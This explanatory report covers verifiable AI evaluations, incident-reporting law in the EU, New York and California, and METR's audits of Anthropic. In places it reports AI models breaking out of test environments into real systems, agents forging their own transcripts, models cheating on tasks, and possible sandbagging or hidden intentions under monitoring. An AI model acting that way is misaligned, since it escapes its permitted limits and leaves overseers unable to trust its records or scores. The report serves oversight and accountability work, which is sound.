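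In early 2026, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) still called zero-knowledge proofs "prohibitive", and Bicakci considered them impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters. On November 2, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company built with outside researchers. FlashProve can prove that a reply came from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active per token.

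FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on a single H100 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). A proof for 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can check it in about 17 seconds. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). FlashProve's speed works out to about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens, but it reaches that speed by processing requests in batches.

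Proving a reply still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as generating it. Bugs are also a risk. The team wrote machine-checked proofs of the system's main security properties, but Pogorelec notes that there is no guarantee that the paper, the checked design and the running code all match.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a rival to FlashProve and points out several of FlashProve's limits. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely next one. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that models normally make between likely words, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short.

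Sable proves the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stops. It took 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B, and can handle up to 16,384 tokens. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, and therefore recommends the current version for open models. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely token only 86.3% of the time, so a proved score might differ from the original model's.

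There may be other systems of similar size. The start-up Attestable has described proofs for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable's launch post gives neither the proving time nor the name of the proof system.

| | Attestable Audits | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 8 billion parameters | 400 billion | 32 billion |
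| Extra cost | About 48 times the price per token on a GPU | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times the running time |
| What readers must trust | The chip maker and the enclave's software | The cryptography and the checking software | The cryptography and the checking software |
| Can the developer hide the weights? | Yes | Yes | Only for a limited number of proofs |
| Can the evaluator hide the questions? | Yes | No | No |

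The overheads aren't strictly comparable because each team used different hardware and a different baseline. For secret tests, the last row may matter more than overhead. FlashProve and Sable need the prompt to produce a proof, so a developer that runs them on its own machines sees every question. Either system could run inside an enclave, but readers would then have to trust the chip maker to keep the questions secret.

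These proofs also cover only the model's own calculations. If a model uses a tool during a test, the proof can show that the model wrote a particular command after reading a particular output, but not that the tool produced that output. The grading needs separate evidence too, though an evaluator can grade the answers to a short set of questions itself. A long test with tools, such as the ones in which models broke into outside systems in 2026, still involves far more tokens than the 1,024 that FlashProve handles at a time.

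Checking only part of the calculation takes less compute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals a small sample. On the 7-billion-parameter model, making the commitment took about 6 milliseconds and checking the sample took about 12. The guarantee is weaker, because a small sample can miss a change elsewhere in the calculation.

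### Connecting a protected run to a log

Several designs preserve attestations by storing them in an append-only log. Bicakci proposes this for public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications. For each application, the log would hold the hash of the original file, the hash of the text that the model read, the measurement of the model and its scoring rules, the time and the result. An applicant who appealed could then find out whether the agency had used the declared model on the full application.

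An operator who combines enclaves with a log can still show readers a different log from the one the service writes to, because both logs can run the expected software and pass every check. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with CORDE, a system for AI services that handle private user data.

In CORDE, the log runs in its own enclave and creates a key there that serves as its identity. The AI service is tied to that one log and reports the key to users before they send any data. When users later ask for their records, they check that the same key signed them. The service can't send user data to anyone until the log has confirmed an entry with the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. In a test with AI agents that used many outside services, this added 0.44% to the time each task took.

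A safety test could use the same rule: the enclave would withhold a score until the log confirmed that it had recorded the run. The operator could still destroy the log. CORDE users would see an error if this happened, but Shiina and colleagues acknowledge that users may be unable to distinguish it from an accidental crash. Copies held by outside parties would help, as they do with other logs.

Enclaves could also let evaluators study a model's internal calculations, which might reveal dangerous knowledge that a developer tried to remove, or an ability that the model doesn't show in its answers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface through which evaluators could request such measurements without receiving the weights, and a further system to limit what leaves the enclave. The hardware is ready for this, according to the proposal, but nobody has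 yet built and tested the interface.

### Broken chips and bad tests

Enclaves require readers to trust the chip maker instead of the developer. In the *Attestable Audits* prototype, Amazon supplies both the hardware and the signature, which would create a conflict of interest if the test were of one of Amazon's own models. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on chips from several makers, so that readers can choose which maker's signature to trust. But every extra chip also has to hold the secret model and questions, and a flaw in any of them could leak both.

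Researchers have published several attacks on protected processors. Some reveal secrets through patterns in the encrypted memory, some disrupt the protected software with badly timed signals, and others give the chip false information about where its data are stored. Chip makers can fix many such flaws, and recipients can reject attestations from outdated software, but old test records are harder to repair. If researchers break a chip in 2028, an auditor may no longer be sure about a score the chip signed in 2026. A log entry from before the discovery would help, but someone might have already known about the flaw.

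Physical access to the machine also matters, because an AI developer that tests models in its own data centre could spend as long as it likes tampering with the hardware. It would be safer to run important tests in a building that neither the developer nor the evaluator controls.

Even perfect hardware can produce a valid attestation for a flawed test. The enclave's MMLU score was 51.4% with wrongly formatted answers counted as failures, and would be 57.4% with those answers excluded. In a test of dangerous knowledge, the same flaw would make a model look safer than it is. An attestation also can't show that the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, or that the model didn't recognise the test and hold back.

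### Is the tested model the one people use?

A developer could have a cautious model tested and then release a more capable one. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the developer may have a commercial reason to do so, since the version that does best in a safety test may not sell best. An attestation of the test can't rule this out, because it describes only one run on one machine.

The deployed model therefore needs an attestation too. In *Attestable Audits*, users send their prompts to another enclave, which downloads the test's attestation from the log, hashes its model and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in the attestation. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the prompt, the reply, the model and its test score.

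Some companies already offer protected machines to customers who want privacy, and OpenAI said in November that it was testing such a service (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*). If public logs keep the attestations, an auditor can later check which software ran on a given day. But protected hardware doesn't make the whole service safe. A researcher recently planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone using them. The marketplace OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that ran only protected machines.

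FlashProve would also let an evaluator and a customer compare the two models by checking the replies they receive against the same published commitment. Proving every reply would be far too expensive, but spot checks might be affordable. At FlashProve's current cost, proving one reply in every 1,000 would add about 7% to 9% to the developer's computing bill. If 300 randomly chosen replies all passed, the auditor could use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of replies came from a different model. The developer would have to store every reply before learning which ones the auditor would pick. The auditor would also need to check more than one token, since a cheaper model will often choose the same next word.

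The attestation should cover the model's whole configuration, because its behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and safeguards as well as its weights. For example, a hash of the weights alone probably couldn't distinguish Anthropic's Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1, because they differ in their safeguards. But if the hash covers the whole configuration, even a small change to a safeguard would produce a new one, and someone would have to decide which changes require a new test.

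### Runs that nobody publishes

A developer could run an attested test eight times and publish only the best result. All eight attestations would be genuine, and the published one would not reveal the other seven runs. The enclave in *Attestable Audits* is designed to publish every score itself, but the machine's operator can prevent this by cutting the enclave's network connection.

The evaluator can prevent some of this by keeping control of the questions. Each new enclave has its own key, so the evaluator has to encrypt and send the test again for every run. If it has sent the test eight times and the log shows one score, it can ask about the other seven. This works only if the enclave runs the test once per upload and nobody can reset it to an earlier state. Schnabl and colleagues leave replay protection out of their published protocol, so a working system would need to add it.

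Most safety tests don't have this protection because the developer writes the questions and can use them whenever it likes. An enclave that logged the start of every run would reveal abandoned attempts on that machine. But the developer could still try the test on an ordinary server first and use the enclave only once it expected a good score. Neither an attestation nor a zero-knowledge proof can rule this out, because each covers only a calculation that someone chose to present.

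## Record-keeping rules in the European Union, New York and California

Developers can choose which test results to present unless a law requires them to keep and hand over the rest. The European Union, New York and California now have such laws for the most capable AI models. The European rules require far more detail than the American ones, but none of the three jurisdictions requires developers to keep full transcripts or make their records tamper-evident. New York passed a stricter clause on test records in 2025, then repealed it before it took effect.

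### What the European Code of Practice asks for

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act itself contains little about records. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these providers to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay".

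Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The relevant part is its *Safety & Security Chapter*, whose drafters assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

The main record is the Model Report, which a signatory gives to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time it puts a model on the market. Under Measure 7.3, the report has to contain:

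- all evaluation results that help in understanding the model's systemic risks
- how the developer ran and scored each evaluation, how it drew out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human ones
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- any particular transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk
- the access and resources that internal testers and outside evaluators had.

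The AI Office can later ask for a larger random sample. The report must also explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

Signatories also write a Framework, a standing document that sets out their risk thresholds. They must approve it at least two weeks before a model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. This is the closest the Code comes to pre-registration, because an outside body receives a dated copy of the thresholds. But two weeks before release is late, because the developer has probably seen most of its results by then.

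Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update the Model Report if something, such as a serious incident or a near miss, materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risks. The developer must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that says what changed and why. The developer must send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. As long as the office keeps the old one, the developer can't rewrite its earlier conclusions unnoticed, even though the Code doesn't mention hashes. ClinicalTrials.gov protects old trial plans in much the same way.

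Measure 10.1 requires the developer to keep, in its own records, a detailed description of its evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. This period never starts for a model that never goes on the market, which is a problem because some of the most worrying behaviour in 2026 came from internal research models. The developer must also keep track of its key decisions on risk, but it may wait until the AI Office asks before compiling this information in one place. A file compiled years later, by staff who know what the regulator is looking for, is much weaker evidence than notes made at the time.

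### Incident reports under the Code

According to one recital in this chapter of the Code, information about the events leading up to an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the developer learns of the incident, so developers need to keep track of that information beforehand. The same recital states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Measure 9.2 lists what a report should cover. It includes the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the developer's response, and a root cause analysis with the model's inputs and outputs. If the developer doesn't know something yet, it has to record that in the report. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

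| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The time starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger the duty. The developer must then submit updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Measure 9.4 requires the developer to keep the documentation for at least five years.

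The rules are weaker for near misses. A near miss can require the developer to update the Model Report, and a report on a serious incident should include any pattern of near misses connected to it. But a developer has no deadline for reporting a near miss on its own. Experience in aviation suggests that this loses many useful warnings.

### Neither tamper-evidence nor full transcripts

No measure in the chapter calls for hashes, outside timestamps or an append-only log of test results, and none requires developers to keep every transcript. A signatory could send the AI Office its results, its descriptions and five samples per evaluation, then delete everything else. Two provisions discourage this, though neither specifies how long developers must keep transcripts. The AI Office may ask for more samples, which a developer can't supply if it has deleted them. The Code also calls for evaluations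 to be reproducible, and suggests that a developer could show this by securely giving the AI Office its test data and code.

The omission is odd because the same chapter calls for similar tools to protect model weights, including a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights and, where appropriate, attested trusted execution environments. It also defines insider threats to include AI models. The drafters evidently worried much more about someone stealing a model than about a person or an AI model changing the records of a model's behavior.

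A signatory to the Code may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's test without permission. This helps keep test questions secret, but the evaluator may then have the only complete record, and the Code sets no retention period for evaluators.

### What five random samples would find

The five samples in Measure 7.3 are there to let the AI Office interpret results independently. They work well for common behaviour and very badly for rare behaviour. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered 141,006 runs and found six runs in which a model had attacked a real outside system. Suppose all of these had been one evaluation. The probability that five random samples include at least one of the six is

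1 − C(141,000, 5) / C(141,006, 5) ≈ 5 × 6 / 141,006 ≈ 0.0002

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five runs out of n. That is about 0.02%, or one chance in 4,700. To have an even chance of catching one, the AI Office would need about 15,400 samples. For a 95% chance it would need about 55,400, or 39% of all the runs.

The assumption undercounts the samples the Code requires, since those runs came from many tests and the Code asks for five samples from each. If there had been 100 evaluations of equal size, the AI Office would have received 500 samples, and its chance of seeing an incident run would have risen to about 2%. By contrast, five random samples from AISI's cyber test, where 9 of the 43 runs included unauthorised actions, would have had about a 71% chance of including at least one of those nine.

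Measure 7.3 also calls for any transcript that materially changes the understanding of a risk, but a developer can only pick out transcripts it knows about, and Anthropic did not know about these until July. Someone also has to recognise what a sampled transcript shows. The developer draws the samples itself, and the measure doesn't specify how, so the AI Office can't easily tell whether the developer kept its first random draw or drew again.

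### Who has to comply

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta said that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025).

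The Act still binds companies that don't sign the code of practice. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must demonstrate compliance through other means. It is much less clear what those means should include. Article 55 doesn't mention random samples, changelogs or a five-day deadline, so the AI Office would have to argue that a non-signatory's own methods fall short of the Act's general wording.

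These duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It gained these powers on August 2, 2026, and the AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, and order corrective measures. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

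The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers. In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's break-ins after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

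A request for information is an early step, but it can only obtain documents that the developer chose to keep, and the regulator needs staff to read them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had also called for many more staff.

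### New York's two versions

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required a large developer to record its specific tests and their results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The developer had to keep this information for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

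Hochul signed the Act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In March 2026 she signed the amending bill, S8828, which replaced the Act's entire text. The new text, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027, and no longer includes the clause on replicable test records.

| | Signed in December 2025 | In force from January 2027 |
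|---|---|---|
| Test records | Detailed enough for others to replicate the tests | Published summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Retention | Deployment plus five years | Five years, for redacted material only |
| Release | Banned if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

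The retention rule in the new text covers only information that a developer redacts from its published documents. A developer may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule does not cover the test records behind a published document, so a developer that publishes a short, vague summary without redactions does not have to keep anything under it.

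Supporters of the change mainly argued for consistency. Hochul presented the deal as building on California's law, so that large developers would face one standard in both states. Industry critics had called the 2025 bill too broad and warned of inconsistent state rules. The findings at the start of S8828 support mandatory, standardised disclosures on the grounds that not all developers provide enough information voluntarily. They include no reason for dropping the clause on test records, and arguably support keeping it.

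There are reasonable objections to that clause. "Sufficient detail" is hard to define for a test in which an AI agent works for ten hours with tools that change from week to week, and a third party can't replicate much without the model. Detailed instructions for a biological test are also dangerous in the wrong hands, but this objection is weaker because the clause only required developers to keep the records, not to publish them.

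The clause would also have done less than its supporters might have hoped. It covered only the testing procedure and results, so a developer could have kept its scripts and scores and thrown away the transcripts. Anthropic's set-up files described its test environments as sealed, so someone replicating the test from those files would have built a properly sealed environment and seen no break-in. Still, the clause would have let an outsider check a suspiciously low score on a dangerous-capability test, and nothing in the new text does this.

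### What New York will require in 2027

The new Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can include these summaries in a system card.

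Large developers also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This may be one of the more useful provisions, since a developer can use a model inside the company for months before anyone outside hears of it. But the developer again writes the summaries itself, and the public can't obtain them through freedom-of-information requests.

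Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Members of the public can also report incidents. From 2028, the office will publish anonymised annual reports.

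The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general would have to compare a published summary with the underlying results to prove that it was misleading, but the Act doesn't require the developer to keep those results.

The new office could fix some of this. It can make rules to implement the Act, and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. Requiring developers to submit hashes of their test logs seems to fit that wording. It is less certain that the office could require them to keep the logs, because keeping a log is neither reporting nor publishing it, and a developer could challenge such a rule in court.

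### California and the federal government

California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on January 1, 2026, a year before New York's. New York's replacement text copies much of it, including the thresholds, the published framework, the summaries, the five-year retention period for redacted material and the definition of a critical safety incident. Developers in California have 15 days to report an incident, instead of New York's 72 hours, and they report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

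SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which New York's Act does not. A developer may not punish an employee for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to act, that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. Whistleblower protection may do more to expose incomplete records than any retention rule, since an employee may know about an eighth run when the log shows only seven. But the protection covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across a message board used by AI agents might not qualify.

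Congress could override both state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a proposed federal law to pre-empt them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so pre-emption depends on Congress or judges.

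Federal law could also go further than the states. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy run its own testing programme and let it demand a developer's code, training data and weights. The department would then have its own records of the tests and wouldn't need to trust the developer's. New York's Act allows for a more modest federal rule. If the federal government adopts incident-reporting requirements at least as strict as the state's, the New York office can accept compliance with those instead, as long as it gets copies of the reports.

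### Would the 2026 break-ins have been reportable?

Almost everyone now agrees that the break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026 were serious, so they are a good check on these definitions. The answers below describe how each law would have applied if it had been fully in force at the time.

| Rule | OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, within 5 days | Probably, within 5 days |
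| EU AI Act without the Code | Arguable | Arguable, most clearly where a model read personal data |
| New York's 2025 text | Probably, within 72 hours | Probably, within 72 hours |
| New York from 2027, and California | Doubtful | Probably not |

The Code names serious cybersecurity breaches and cyberattacks, which describes these events well, but it gives precedence to the Act's definitions. According to a summary by DLA Piper (2025), the Act defines a serious incident by its results: a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that exposes a few hundred rows of data might cause none of these. Meta hasn't signed the Code, so only the Act's definition would apply to the break-in by one of its models during a test.

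Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A test that was supposed to be sealed but was accidentally connected to the internet doesn't fit neatly into either category. The Code, however, covers a model's whole life, including development before release. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

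OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face case, according to Herbosch. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, nevertheless complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. In another case, the RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the duty to report applies. Because the threshold is so vague, a developer can keep an incident off the official record without clearly breaking the rules.

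The American definition is clearer and much narrower. A critical safety incident in New York or California is one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
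- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or was injured in the break-ins, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the incidents could meet the definition only through deception. Some of OpenAI's agents forged entries in their own transcripts. Because the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception, the forgeries might qualify if they showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reasonably argue that they only showed agents cheating on a test. Anthropic's incidents fit the definition even less well, since the company has not said that its models deceived it in order to break in. Neither state law would cover a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, however capable it was.

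New York's 2025 text would probably have covered both companies' incidents. Its list of safety incidents included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls. The event also had to be evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but it did not need to have hurt anyone. The March amendment therefore removed the duty to report the kind of event that developers disclosed four months later.

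Even under the strictest of these rules, the deadline is counted from when the developer learns of an incident. For Anthropic's January break-in, the five days would have started only in August, when the company came across the transcripts. For the three incidents it found by July 24, the Code's deadline would have been July 29, a day before Anthropic told the public. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts in the spring, or had never searched them, it would not have missed any deadline.

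## METR's reviews of Anthropic: what outside auditors were shown

The EU's AI Office can now demand documents from AI developers, but independent auditors still see only what a developer agrees to show them. The best-documented case is METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments since 2025 and published detailed notes on what it received. Most of these reviews examine a *risk report*, in which Anthropic explains why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR now sees far more than it did in its first review, but much of the evidence behind its latest conclusions is secret.

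### The 2025 pilot and the assurance checklist

Anthropic's first risk report covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered the risk very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what Anthropic shared between August and October. METR received redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, sample data from alignment tests, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds.

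METR then sent Anthropic an *assurance checklist*, a list of ten assumptions that its analysis depended on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. For example, METR wanted to know whether:

- Anthropic had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability
- training had penalised the model for writing about deception or scheming in its reasoning
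- anyone had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test, at any stage of training
- Anthropic knew of tools or settings that made the model more capable and had not told METR.

METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, presumably so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. The questions are public, but the answers are not.

Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This mattered because such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions, and Anthropic's argument relied partly on reading the model's reasoning. Anthropic apparently had no quick way to look up which training tasks had rewarded or penalised the reasoning, and nothing suggests that it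 meant to mislead METR.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the official answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had completed one interview. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee can't know enough to confirm ten assumptions about training across the company.

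Another important number was Anthropic's estimate of *effective compute*, the computing power a developer would have needed to get the same performance with a fixed set of methods. The estimate helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. Anthropic explained its method, but METR could not directly verify the figures.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might have learned to misbehave without reasoning about it in words, in which case Anthropic's tests could have missed it. METR also recommended that Anthropic do more to collect and document incidents, and share them with reviewers. Anthropic's case relied partly on having found no concerning incidents, which is weak evidence if nobody has been recording them systematically.

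### Sixteen employees and a survey

The next review started on February 11, 2026, and covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR finished a draft two weeks later. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report, including five passages that the public can't read, and answered more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic had to show that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to be dangerous, and its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The risk report stated that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But METR found in the system card that three of the 16 had originally answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

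Anthropic seems to have followed up only with the people who gave the worrying answer, and METR thought this might have put pressure on them. The follow-up may still have been reasonable, since people misread survey questions. METR could spot the problem because Anthropic had published the original counts, but it could not judge how serious the problem was without a detailed description of the follow-up.

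After private explanations from Anthropic, METR dropped three of its other objections and downgraded a fourth from significant to minor. The fourth concerned an automated scan of Anthropic's training environments for tasks that might teach a model to seek power. The scan had failed on 4% of the environments. Anthropic told METR that a basic human check had found nothing more worrisome in those than in the rest, and METR largely accepted this. In its review, METR often says that such an explanation satisfied it without saying what the explanation was.

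The risk report included results from SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without being caught. Anthropic told METR in a private answer that the experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the test than reported. That made the model slightly less worrying, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

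METR also had its own records, which did not come from Anthropic. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for Opus 4.5. It warned that the comparison is rough because it had used different infrastructure and cheating-detection methods for the two models. Still, METR used these records to question Anthropic's claim that training had given the model a largely honest character.

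METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It was sensible to consider this, but it means that part of METR's confidence came from events after release and not from the risk report.

METR also advised Anthropic to expand monitoring of its coding product, Claude Code, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. If Anthropic checks a random 10% of sessions and a model misbehaves in five, there is a 59% chance that it checks none of the five.

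Anthropic revised its report in March, and METR removed two significant objections and six minor ones. METR (2026) did not change its overall verdict. Anthropic had the right to veto publication in both rounds but didn't use it, though METR reworded one minor point that had revealed too much about how the model was trained.

METR was less satisfied with another part of Anthropic's work that spring, the argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research in any field. METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to take account of planned changes, but still did not think that Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion.

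### From a veto to company laptops

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as with colleagues. It gave up its veto over what METR publishes but can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model designs. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified.

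METR's next review came out five days later, still under the old terms. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal August risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. They believed this mainly because the models were not capable enough, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

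Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case from eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably prevent much of the harm if such misalignment existed. If METR is right, most of the reassurance comes from the claim about covert abilities and will weaken as models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

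The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding each example, but an auditor who carefully read everything it had published would still have judged the monitoring too favourably without knowing it.

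On November 5, METR published its first results from the wider access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk. However, METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is supposed to give notice before the risk becomes serious.

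The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts would want to examine it themselves.

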